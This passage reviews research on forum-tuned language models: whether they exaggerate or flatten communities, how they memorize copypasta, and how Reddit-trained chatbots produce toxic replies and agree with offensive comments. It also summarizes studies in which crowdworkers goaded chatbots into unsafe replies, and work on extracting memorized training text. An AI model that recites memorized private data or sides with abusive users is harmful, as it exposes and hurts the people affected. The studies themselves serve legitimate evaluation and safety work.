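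Other studies report flattening, in which simulated members of a group resemble one another too closely. Skobelev and colleagues cite several, including a comparison of 15 models across seven surveys. Flattening and caricature can occur together. If 60% of a group holds a view and a model expresses it 95% of the time, the group looks both more uniform and more committed to that view than it is. If only 10% hold an extreme view, the same narrowing could make that view disappear from the output.

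Skobelev and colleagues also provide the main evidence that neither distortion is inevitable. They measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same question match. If three registers make up 60%, 30% and 10% of answers, that chance is 46%, and it rises to 65% at a temperature of 0.5. In their analysis, the expected difference between a trained model's chance of a match and people's is the sum of three terms. The first two, the variation between training runs and the square of the model's average error, make matches more likely. The third makes them more likely if the model overproduces answers that are already common among people, and less likely if it overproduces rare ones. In the latter case it can outweigh the other two, so limited training data can leave a model either too uniform or too varied.

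In the researchers' survey and programming experiments, the assistants showed both faults before tuning, and the excess uniformity was worst on the international survey. Tuning on enough human answers largely corrected the survey results, even when the researchers compared the models with respondents whose answers were not in the training data.

Putting examples in a prompt is a weaker substitute for fine-tuning on a community's posts. Sorensen and colleagues gave base models and assistants several examples of a person's answers or of another source's output, then asked them to predict the next one. Assistants were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. If a prompted assistant caricatures a community, that is therefore poor evidence that a base model fine-tuned on thousands of the community's posts would exaggerate in the same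 way.

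## Memorization of repeated slogans, copypasta and slurs

A base model fine-tuned on a forum's posts could still exaggerate the forum if the archive contains the same text many times. Members of many forums repeat slogans and share copypasta, blocks of text that people paste repeatedly, often as a joke. Bots also post standard notices. A language model can memorize such text, and how often it then reproduces the text does not rise in proportion to the number of copies.

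### Passages, templates and words

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a strict test for memorization. The model receives the text that comes just before a passage in its training data, and the software always picks the most likely next token. If the output matches the passage exactly, the passage is extractable. The passages were 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

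Copypasta and bot notices fit this definition well when their wording stays the same. Other repeated text follows a template whose details change. A forum joke, for example, might name a new politician each time. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found web adverts for flights that were almost identical except for the places and dates. A model that has learned a template can fill it with names that no member ever used, and a test for exact copies will miss the result.

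Slurs mostly behave like other frequent words. A slur is often only a token or two long, and members use it in many different sentences, so the model learns how likely the word is in each context instead of recalling a passage. The share of outputs that contain it should therefore stay near the base rate, though brief training or narrow decoding can shift it, as with other properties. Slurs inside copypasta are an exception. If a fifth of a slur's uses come from one copypasta, those uses will rise or fall with it, so an evaluator should count them separately.

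A model can also complete a passage it has never seen if the passage is predictable enough. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the same test on text from the Pile, a public dataset that it wasn't trained on. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a model of similar size trained on the Pile completed 40%.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested models on four books published after the models were trained, and could extract only copyright notices and quotations from older sources, such as a Bible verse. A well-known copypasta may likewise have been in a base model's original training data, so an evaluator has to test the model both before and after tuning.

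### Model size, copies and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated passages. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages the models could complete by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. These percentages are high because of the sample. The researchers estimated that this model had memorized at least 1% of the whole dataset.

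An amplification ratio depends on what a model writes without a prompt, not on what it can recite when prompted with training text. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, had models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generate text without a prompt, then searched the output for 100-character sequences from the training data. On average, a sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one.

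When Kandpal and colleagues scaled the generated text to the size of the training set, repeated sequences appeared far fewer times in the output than in the training data, so the models did not amplify them. The shortfall was largest for sequences with few copies. Repetition therefore raised a sequence's frequency in the output from near zero towards its frequency in the training data.

A likely reason for the steep rise is that the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model has 50 tokens of a copypasta left to write. If it gives each correct token a probability of 80%, it will complete the text without error about once in 70,000 attempts. At 90% it will succeed about once in 194 attempts, and at 99% about 61% of the time. Extra copies that make each token slightly more likely can thus make the whole text far more likely, while a one-token slur gains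 only the slight increase.

Training and sampling choices also affect how much a model copies. Kandpal and colleagues found that training for twice as many passes roughly tripled the number of sequences the model copied, regardless of how often each appeared in the training data. Sampling settings that favour likely tokens also increased copying. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages up to 256 times each into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and found that memorization depends on a passage's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. A forum archive is usually far smaller than either set, so the same number of copies should lead to more memorization. *Hubble* also found that models can forget passages that stop appearing during training, so a model trained on posts in date order may forget old copypasta.

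Removing duplicates from training data sharply reduces how much of it a model reproduces verbatim. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, a collection of web pages. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on C4 for one pass and had it write without prompts. Exact copies of training passages at least 50 tokens long made up 1.9% of its output tokens, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% for models trained on deduplicated versions of C4. Kandpal and colleagues later generated a million samples from the original model and from one of the models trained on deduplicated data. The number of different 400-character training sequences in the output fell from about 1.4 million to 68,000.

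Repetition can also harm a model's other output. For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on data that was 90% unique and 10% copies of a small subset. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model predict new text about as well as a model half its size. Far fewer or far more repeats did less damage. The researchers suspect that the damage peaks when the model can memorize the repeated text, but only by using much of its capacity.

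The damage was worst for copying from earlier in the same text. With 3% repeated data at the most harmful number of repeats, some models did only as well on a copying test as models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the damage was equivalent to at most a 15% reduction in size. A forum model with this fault might fail to pick up a name from earlier in a thread. But Hernandez and colleagues trained their models from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned model can already copy when fine-tuning begins. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) examines repetition of the whole dataset instead of a small part. The harm grew more than proportionally with the number of repeats, and more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets, though the models still learned something from repeated text.

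### What fine-tuned models memorize

Studies disagree about which fine-tuning method causes the most memorization, partly because they measure different things. *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes GPT-2 and tries to identify training texts from the probabilities the model gives them, while wrongly flagging no more than 10% of new texts. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) runs similar tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but reports the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random new one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) instead checks generated text with plagiarism-detection software.

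| Study and measure | All weights tuned | Only the last layer or layers tuned | Small adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues: training texts identified, Wikipedia data | 19.2% | 81.6% | 15.2% to 16.8% |
| Hou and colleagues: ranking score, Wikipedia data | 0.9999 | 0.889 | 0.787 |
| Wang and Li: generated texts that paraphrase a training text, 20 copies of each | Over 50% | Near zero | Near zero |

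The last row is the most relevant to a forum model's output, because a model can give a post a suspiciously high probability without ever generating it. The adapters in the last two rows are LoRA adapters, and Wang and Li found almost no copying from them even after 200 exposures to each text (20 copies over ten training passes). They ran this test on the smallest GPT-2. In a separate experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fewer than five generated samples closely resembled a training text.

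Adapters can still memorize. In Hou and colleagues' tests, LoRA scored no better than guessing on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters but reached 0.787 on the 7-billion-parameter model. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that an adapter's capacity for memorized material is finite and grows with its rank. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorization after 20 passes of LoRA training on records of up to 25 tokens. Memorization fell sharply when the researchers joined such records into long sequences. Many forum posts are that short, so training on each post separately could make recitation more likely than training on whole threads.

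The number of passes over the training data affects memorization with any method that changes the weights. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5-base, a small model, on conversations between patients and doctors. They then prompted it with the openings of training texts and used a plagiarism detector to compare its output with the rest of each text.

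| Passes through the data | Outputs that matched a training text |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 8.3% |

One pass over the training data had no visible effect. Even after ten passes, only 0.02% of outputs were exact copies, and most of the rest were paraphrases. The 8.3% figure comes from always picking the most likely token, and sampling at a temperature of 1 lowered it to 3.7%. However, conversations with doctors rarely become copypasta, so these results describe ordinary posts better than the texts the forum likes to repeat.

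Larger models may memorize sooner. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight passes over at most 5,000 examples. Verbatim memorization rose sharply in the first few passes, often before the models reached their best performance at predicting new text. Trainers often stop when loss on new posts is lowest, which may therefore be too late. Slack and Al Moubayed also found that partial overlap with a training text, measured in runs of four to six tokens, usually rises before exact recall does. Stopping training when average overlap reached a threshold reduced memorization with little loss of performance.

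A larger dataset does not necessarily keep a model from memorizing individual texts. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found near-perfect memorization after 16 passes over the training set, whether it held 200 examples or 3,200.

Fine-tuning on forum posts often lasts only one or two passes, which should leave most ordinary posts unmemorized. But copies of a post act much like extra passes. If an archive contains 1,000 copies of a copypasta, two passes train the model on that text 2,000 times, compared with twice for a unique post. Light training is therefore much less effective at preventing memorization of copypasta than of ordinary posts.

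### How a slogan's share could grow

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an archive holds a million posts, including four slogans with different numbers of copies, and a tuned model writes a million new posts. Under proportional growth, each slogan appears as often in the output as in the archive. Under faster growth, a slogan with ten times as many copies appears 100 times as often in the output, which is smaller than the thousandfold increase that Kandpal and colleagues measured. The example assumes that both rules give the same result at 1,000 copies.

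| Copies in the archive | Share of the archive, and of the output under proportional growth | Share of the output under faster growth | Amplification ratio under faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.00001% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5 |

Faster growth can attenuate most slogans and amplify a few. It is uncertain whether any real slogan passes the crossover, because the models Kandpal and colleagues tested generally stayed below the proportional line. More training could move the crossover. For example, if doubling the training passes triples every slogan's output, the crossover falls from 1,000 copies to about 333.

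The slogan with 1,000 copies is ten times as common in the archive as the one with 100, but it would be 100 times as common in the output, wherever the crossover falls. The model would therefore make the forum's repertoire look narrower than it is, even if it used every slogan too rarely.

The effect on the overall rate of abuse could be small. Suppose that 10% of forum posts are abusive, including the 5,000 copies of the most common slogan, and that the model reproduces everything else in its original proportions. If the slogan grows from 0.5% of forum posts to 2.5% of the model's output, the total rate of abuse rises only to 11.8%. If the most copied text is a polite bot notice instead, the same growth lowers the rate to 9.8%. Repetition amplifies the text that people or bots copy most, which may not be the forum's most extreme content.

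No published study appears to compare copypasta's share of a forum archive with its share of a tuned model's output. The closest evidence is anecdotal, such as the ban notices from a model tuned on the subreddit WallStreetBets. The claim that tuning amplifies copypasta is therefore inferred from models trained on web pages, books and other text. A direct test would be simple but would need many outputs. If a model matched the archive's proportions, a copypasta that makes up 0.1% of posts should appear about ten times in 10,000 outputs, but chance alone could easily make that four or sixteen.

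### Why edited copies are hard to find

A trainer has to decide what qualifies as a copy before counting or removing any. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) notes that near-duplicates have no universal definition. The simplest method is to search for long stretches of identical text. Lee and colleagues removed repeated stretches of at least 50 tokens, which they found by sorting every possible ending of the dataset alphabetically so that identical stretches lay side by side. This method ignores texts shorter than 50 tokens, which would include most slogans and made up 90% of the entries in a collection of single news sentences.

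MinHash, the usual method for finding inexact copies, breaks each text into overlapping groups of words, often five at a time. The similarity of two texts is the number of groups they share divided by the number of distinct groups across both. Comparing every pair of posts would take too long, so the software converts the groups into numbers called hashes, keeps a small selection for each text and compares those. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) used this method on 200,000 news articles with a similarity threshold of 0.6 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet.

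This method easily misses edited copies of short texts, because changing one word in the middle alters all five groups that contain it. The table assumes that the changed words are far apart. The last column shows the chance that Lee and colleagues' software will flag a pair as a possible match, calculated with their formula.

| Length of copypasta | Words changed | Similarity | Chance of a possible match |
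|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 1 | 0.52 | 0.1% |
| 100 words | 1 | 0.90 | Nearly 100% |
| 100 words | 4 | 0.66 | 9% |
| 100 words | 6 | 0.52 | 0.1% |

Members who adapt copypasta to each new target can easily change six words in a hundred. A reader would recognise the edited text at once, but the software would almost always miss it. Lowering the threshold would find more edited copies but would also match posts that merely share a stock phrase.

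Small edits hardly reduce memorization. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100-token sequences into books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them for one pass. They measured how well the model's probabilities separated these sequences from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90, and ten versions with four tokens replaced in each gave 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced in each, the score was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single exact copy. *Merlin* (2026) cites a figure of about 0.8 for how much an inexact copy contributes relative to an exact one. At that rate, 1,000 edited versions of a copypasta would contribute about as much to memorization as 800 identical copies.

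Software can also compare messages by meaning. *Unmasking information manipulation* (2023) converted messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured the distance between them. On a purpose-built test set, the better of two systems separated copypasta, rewordings and translations from unrelated messages with 99.2% precision and recall. Real forums are harder because two members may independently express the same opinion. A trainer who removed their posts as copies would lose evidence of how common the opinion is.

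Copypasta also changes gradually as people edit each other's versions. The first version may resemble the second, and the second the third, even though the first and third have little in common. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, 5% of the groups with three or more articles contained a pair that was less similar than the threshold. Trainers who keep one text from such a group would discard versions that differ considerably.

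### Whether a trainer should remove the copies

There is good reason to deduplicate the corpus if the goal is a model that writes new posts. Lee and colleagues found that deduplication greatly reduced recitation and shortened training without making models worse at predicting text. It also helps protect privacy on forums where members repeatedly paste someone's address or other private details, because a model is much less likely to recite text it has seen only once. Deduplication also keeps a few busy spammers or bots from dominating the output.

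However, Lee and colleagues did not study the drawbacks of deduplication, which could be considerable for a forum because repetition is part of how members talk. Reducing the slogan with 5,000 copies to a single post would cut its share from 0.5% to about 0.0001%, giving it the same weight as a remark made only once. A model trained on the result would probably almost never use the forum's best-known slogan. Deleting identical posts would also remove thousands of short replies, such as "source?" or "lol", that members wrote independently, so the archive would overrepresent long, original posts.

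As a compromise, a trainer could remove notices from known bots, keep members' short replies and limit the number of copies of longer texts. Keeping one copy per member would show how many people use a copypasta, though this is impossible on an anonymous board such as /pol/. The trainer could also choose the limit by its effect on the output. In the illustration, keeping about 2,200 of the 5,000 copies would bring the slogan back to its original 0.5% of posts. A trainer would have to find this number by trial, since the growth curve for any given forum is unknown.

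Deduplication also changes the base rate used to calculate an amplification ratio. Suppose that abusive copies of one slogan make up 5% of an archive and other abuse makes up another 5%. Reducing the slogan to a single copy lowers the base rate from 10% to about 5.3%. A model that matches the cleaned corpus then has a ratio of 1 relative to that corpus but about 0.53 relative to the original archive.

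## Toxicity in chatbots trained on Reddit threads

Most forum posts reply to another post, so a forum model's rate of abuse depends partly on what it is replying to. From about 2017 to 2022, researchers studied this in chatbots trained mainly on Reddit or Twitter conversations. Developers no longer build leading chatbots this way, but the results are still relevant here because several of the studies compared a model's replies with human replies or with its training data.

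### From reply chains to chatbots

A model needs millions of messages paired with replies to learn conversation. Reddit had them on almost every subject, with each comment attached to the one it answered. To build Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 models on 147 million Reddit exchanges from 2005 to 2017. They treated each discussion as a tree and used every path from the opening post to a final reply as one training example. A comment with ten branches below it would therefore appear in ten examples, so comments that started long arguments probably influenced the model more than comments nobody answered.

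DialoGPT's developers removed training examples whose replies contained a phrase from a large blocklist, and left out many subreddits likely to be offensive. They still warned that the model might agree with unethical or offensive statements, and they withheld the code for generating replies because of occasional toxic output.

In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) describe training Facebook's BlenderBot in two stages. The model first learned to predict Reddit comments from the threads above them, using 1.5 billion examples. The researchers then fine-tuned it on much smaller sets of conversations in which paid workers showed personality, knowledge and empathy. They expected this second stage to also reduce the toxicity learned from Reddit.

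By 2022, the BlenderBot line had moved away from Reddit. The largest version of *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) started from OPT-175B, a general language model trained on several sources, including Reddit. Its developers then fine-tuned it on dialogue, web search and safety tasks, and on feedback people gave in conversations with earlier models. Developers of today's assistants follow the same broad order, first training a general base model and then training it in how to behave.

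### Offensive replies in the models and in the data

*Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017) is one of the earliest studies and one of the closest to a true amplification test. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues trained two small dialogue models, HRED and VHRED, on Twitter conversations, then used the same classifier to score both the Twitter data and the models' replies to conversations held back from training.

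| Text | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter conversations | 3.63% | 0.63% |
| HRED, random sampling | 4.06% | 0.65% |
| VHRED, random sampling | 3.60% | 0.47% |
| HRED, beam search | 0.21% | 0.01% |
| VHRED, beam search | 0.48% | 0.06% |

The amplification ratios for offensive language are 1.12 and 0.99 with random sampling, and 0.06 and 0.13 with beam search. The low beam search ratios are expected for content that makes up a small minority of the data. However, the classifier was crude, and labelled talk of "killing a process" in technical support chats as hate speech until the researchers corrected it.

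In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) matched the prompts more closely. They took 2,000 Reddit threads and compared users' replies with those generated by several models. To detect unsafe language, they used a trained classifier and, separately, a list of unsafe words.

| Source of the replies | Flagged by the classifier | Containing a listed word |
|---|---|---|
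| Reddit users | 16.5% | 8.8% |
| 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on Reddit | 19.3% | 4.9% |
| The same model after polite fine-tuning (BlenderBot) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| DialoGPT | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| DialoGPT, replies of at least 20 tokens | 10.0% | 0.2% |

For the Reddit-only model, the ratio is 1.17 with the classifier and 0.56 with the word list, so whether the same replies count as amplification or attenuation depends on the detector. The classifier's excess of 2.8 percentage points is only slightly larger than the difference chance could easily produce with 2,000 replies on each side.

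DialoGPT's results are even less stable. Requiring longer replies halved its flagged rate on Reddit threads but raised it from 4.4% to 7.9% on polite conversations written by paid workers. The paper also gives two figures for DialoGPT's rate on Reddit, 19.9% in the text and 21.4% in the table. None of this supports a large effect in either direction for an unfiltered Reddit model.

### Agreement with offensive comments

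A chatbot can join in abuse by agreeing with it, without writing anything rude. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied this using 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. They chose half of the threads because a classifier had flagged the last comment as offensive, and half came from subreddits known for toxicity. DialoGPT and GPT-3, a general OpenAI model, each added a reply to every thread. Five crowdworkers per thread then judged which comments were offensive and which agreed with earlier comments.

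When Reddit users replied to an offensive comment, they agreed with it 42% of the time, compared with 13% for safe comments. DialoGPT and GPT-3 reproduced this tendency in a weaker form. They were almost twice as likely to agree with offensive comments as with safe ones, while people were more than three times as likely. The models also wrote fewer offensive replies than people did. Crowdworkers judged 9% of DialoGPT's replies and 19% of GPT-3's to be offensive.

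Baheti and colleagues suggest that users who dislike an offensive comment often ignore it, so the people who reply tend to be sympathetic. A model trained on the replies learns nothing from the readers who stayed silent. If it has to answer every message, it will respond sympathetically to many comments that most readers would have ignored. Its responses could match those of the people who reply and still exaggerate how much support an offensive comment has among readers.

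The researchers also tested the models on 500 threads that ended with an offensive comment. Their classifier flagged 29.6% of DialoGPT's replies and 29.8% of Reddit users' replies. The similarity deserves little weight because the human replies came from a different set of 500 threads, and the classifier was much less accurate on DialoGPT's text than on the labelled data as a whole. The classifier flagged 41.0% of GPT-3's replies, but these were longer (24 words on average, compared with 13 for Reddit users) and so had more room for offensive content.

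Agreement with offensive comments needs its own measure, because a toxicity score for BlenderBot's replies alone would have shown only an improvement over DialoGPT. In a hand check of 250 of these threads, 13.6% of BlenderBot's replies were offensive, compared with 26.0% of DialoGPT's. But BlenderBot agreed with the offensive comment in 26.0% of cases, more than any other model in the check, and often began with a friendly phrase such as "I know, right?" Fine-tuning on polite conversation had probably made it agreeable towards everyone, including people who were being abusive.

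### What the blocklist left behind

DialoGPT's blocklist removed swearing much more effectively than hostility. Among the replies the crowdworkers judged offensive, only 3% of DialoGPT's contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of Reddit users'. DialoGPT's offensive replies were more often personal attacks in ordinary words. Reddit users insulted individuals and a range of social groups, while the models' offensive replies mostly targeted individuals and women.

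Stereotypes expressed without rude words could also pass such a filter. In *RedditBias*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) collected Reddit phrases that express a stereotype about a group, such as the claim that Jews are greedy. They replaced the group's name with that of a dominant group, here Christians, and compared the probabilities DialoGPT gave the two versions. The stereotyped version was significantly more probable in both tests on religion, which covered Jews and Muslims. The differences for gender, race and sexual orientation were not statistically significant. The gender difference leaned towards the stereotype, but in the tests on race and sexual orientation, negative descriptions were slightly more probable for white or straight people.

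The researchers credit the blocklist for the results on race and sexual orientation, because people often express those prejudices in openly offensive language. This explanation is plausible, but they did not train an unfiltered DialoGPT to check it. Their test also compares two groups within one model rather than comparing the model with Reddit, so it cannot show whether training strengthened or weakened any stereotype. A phrase can also be less probable simply because the group's name is a rarer word.

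### How a thread feeds on itself

All of these tests stop after one generated reply. When a model writes a whole thread, each of its posts becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a small error in how often it answers abuse with abuse can grow over the thread.

Suppose that a toxic post draws a toxic reply with chance a, and a clean post draws one with chance b. If a share s of the posts at one point in the thread is toxic, the expected share among the next replies is

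a × s + b × (1 − s)

The share stops changing when this equals s, which happens at

s = b / (1 − a + b)

With b = 0.05, raising a from 0.30 to 0.60 increases the long-run share of toxic posts from 6.7% to 11.1%. It also makes toxic exchanges last longer. If a thread opens with a toxic post, the chances that each of the next three posts is toxic are 30%, 12.5% and 8% when a = 0.30, and 60%, 38% and 26% when a = 0.60.

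The table below shows what happens if a model's a is one tenth higher than the forum's and b is 0.05 for both. "Replies to real posts" means single replies to prompts with the forum's mix of toxic and clean posts.

| Forum's a | Model's a | Toxic share on the forum | In the model's replies to real posts | In threads the model writes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
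| 0.60 | 0.66 | 11.1% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 20.0% | 21.6% | 29.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 33.3% | 36.3% | 83.3% |

The feedback hardly matters on a forum where abuse seldom draws abuse, but where it usually does, a test on single replies can miss most of the excess toxicity. In the third row, such a test gives a ratio of 1.08, but the model's own threads are 1.47 times as toxic as the forum's. In general, an excess of one percentage point in single replies grows to 1/(1 − a + b) points in the long run, using the model's values of a and b, which is almost six points for the model in the third row.

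Feedback can also lower toxicity. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) gave short posts from /pol/ and several subreddits to a small BlenderBot and to a larger bot tuned on Twitter. They scored posts and replies with Perspective and counted anything scoring 0.5 or higher as toxic. Their counts are enough to calculate a and b.

| Bot and source of the posts | Toxic posts | Toxic replies to toxic posts (a) | Toxic replies to clean posts (b) | Toxic replies overall |
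|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small BlenderBot, /pol/ | 28% | 11.3% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| Twitter bot, /pol/ | 28% | 15.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| Small BlenderBot, r/politics | 16% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Twitter bot, r/politics | 16% | 13.1% | 1.7% | 3.6% |

If each bot kept replying to itself, the toxic share of posts would settle at 7.6% for the small BlenderBot and 4.2% for the Twitter bot, assuming that they reacted to their own posts as they did to /pol/'s. A thread that began at /pol/'s 28% would therefore become less toxic. This does not show that a model trained on /pol/ would do the same, because neither bot had learned from the board and both used beam search.

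The finding that drew the most attention was that harmless posts can provoke toxic replies. For the small BlenderBot on /pol/, 62% of the toxic replies followed posts that Perspective had scored as non-toxic. But such posts made up 72% of the prompts, so a non-toxic post was less likely than a toxic one to draw a toxic reply. The non-toxic posts that drew toxic replies were often questions or mentioned race, gender or politics. Some may not have been harmless, since Perspective often misses coded hostility.

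The formula does not account for members remembering more than the last post, moderators stepping in, or people leaving. Most importantly, a real thread can end when nobody wants to answer an insult, whereas a program usually makes the model write another reply. The values of a in an archive describe only the insults that somebody answered. A simulation that continues every thread to a fixed length, as researchers might do with a defunct forum such as Voat, could therefore produce more quarrelling than the forum had, even if each reply were realistic.

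Some indirect evidence suggests that toxicity builds up in conversations with people. Xu and colleagues paid workers to goad chatbots into unsafe replies over conversations of 14 turns. The odds that a bot's reply was unsafe rose by about 15% with each message. The researchers think the workers were learning each bot's weak points, which is likely, but abuse earlier in the conversation could have had the same effect.

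### Attempts to break the cycle

Xu and colleagues also used 180 of these goading conversations as a harder test of their safety methods. Human judges found 57.2% of the Reddit-only model's replies acceptable, and 55.0% of BlenderBot's. Fine-tuning on polite conversations had roughly halved the share of replies flagged in ordinary Reddit threads, but it gave no protection against people trying to provoke the model.

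Adding a separate classifier that checked both sides of the conversation worked much better. When it detected something unsafe, the bot changed the subject. Acceptable replies rose to 87.2%, and to 94.4% when the classifier was also trained on earlier goading conversations. Raters found conversations with these bots about as engaging as those with BlenderBot alone.

The researchers also tried to train the model itself to react the same way. Wherever a training example contained an unsafe message or reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. This directly targets a, the chance that an abusive message gets an abusive reply. On Reddit threads, the share of replies flagged by the classifier fell from 10.0% to 0.9%, but the model changed the subject in 66% of its replies, unlike Reddit users. It scored 75.6% on the goading test, lower than the separate classifier.

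Removing individual unsafe examples from the Reddit data before training a smaller model left 70% of it and cut the flagged rate from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing everything by authors whose posts were more than 12% unsafe left just 30% of the data and cut the rate only to 11.1%. Many unsafe comments evidently came from authors who were usually inoffensive, which agrees with the later finding that occasional abusers write most of Reddit's toxic comments.

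Baheti and colleagues tried to reduce offensive replies and agreement with offensive comments by fine-tuning DialoGPT on replies that a classifier had labelled as both safe and neutral towards the previous comment. In the hand check, offensive replies fell from 26.0% to 18.4%, and agreement with offensive comments from 21.2% to 17.2%.

### Models that play the human user

Researchers have since returned to training on people's side of a conversation, now to simulate realistic users for testing assistants. Shuster and colleagues had pointed out that a chatbot can learn by copying its users only if both sides play similar roles. If people treat the bot as an assistant, a bot that copies them will make requests instead of answering them, which is what a simulated user should do.

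*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's UserLM-8b, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model fine-tuned on the human side of about 344,000 English conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection with users in 192 countries. Each training example contains a short summary of what the user wants and the conversation so far, and the model learns to write the user's next message or end the conversation.

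UserLM-8b predicts real users' messages far better than the assistant version of the same Llama model, with a perplexity of 4.3 compared with 21.4 on messages from people whose conversations were not in the training data. Starting from the base model also gave better results than starting from the assistant. On a measure of variety in opening messages, UserLM-8b scored 94.6%, close to real users (94.0%) and above GPT-4o playing a user (74.4%). A GPT-4o assistant's success on coding and mathematics tasks dropped from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user.

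Good perplexity makes accurate base rates more plausible, but it is weak evidence about rare abuse, which barely affects the loss. The six behavioural tests of UserLM-8b measure variety, how gradually the user reveals a request, when the conversation ends, how human the text seems, and whether the model keeps to its role and its goal, but they do not measure toxicity. The 2025 toxicity figures from Nudo and colleagues are a poor guide here because they come from assistants that were told to imitate X users but were not trained on those users' text.

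Amplification in UserLM-8b would be straightforward to measure. An evaluator could stop held-back WildChat conversations just before a user's message, have the model write that message, and score both the generated and real versions. The base rate has to come from such conversations rather than a forum because people talk differently to machines. Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another person. Feedback should also be weaker than on a forum, since a usually polite assistant writes every other message.

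## What forum-tuned models have been measured to produce

Researchers and hobbyists have tuned models on real forums and published the results. Most compared the output with an untuned model, another community's model or a standard benchmark, but not with the forum's own posts. Several studies that did compare generated posts with real ones used models that were prompted rather than tuned on the forum.

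### Six communities and one base model

The widest study of forum-tuned models is *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, in which Celine Wald and Lukas Pfahler tuned GPT-Neo, an open base model, separately on six archives. Four came from Reddit: WallStreetBets, a stock-trading forum; a group of cryptocurrency forums; posts from across the site that mentioned COVID-19; and NoNewNormal, a since-banned subreddit that opposed pandemic restrictions. The other two were the Muslim forum Ummah and the Christian forum ChristianChat. Each archive supplied between 1.5 and 2.8 million examples, each pairing a post with one comment.

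Wald and Pfahler wrote six short templates, such as "What is your opinion on XYZ?", and filled them with words for 15 social groups. Each model answered each of the resulting 266 prompts 50 times. Two automatic tools scored the 13,300 outputs per model. Detoxify scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and VADER scored sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The table gives the average over the 15 groups.

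| Model | Average toxicity | Average sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo before tuning | 0.060 | 0.245 |
| ChristianChat | 0.062 | 0.224 |
| Ummah | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| COVID-19 posts | 0.139 | 0.010 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.159 | 0.209 |
| NoNewNormal | 0.204 | 0.042 |
| WallStreetBets | 0.403 | −0.003 |

The tuned models all had the same starting model and prompts, so the differences between them come from the archives. Forum text does not always make a model more toxic. Tuning on WallStreetBets raised toxicity nearly sevenfold, but tuning on ChristianChat left it almost unchanged. The study did not score the archives, so it cannot show whether the WallStreetBets model was more toxic than WallStreetBets itself. It also mostly avoids comparing scores across models because the forums' subjects differ. People discussing a disease, for example, use many negative words without being hostile.

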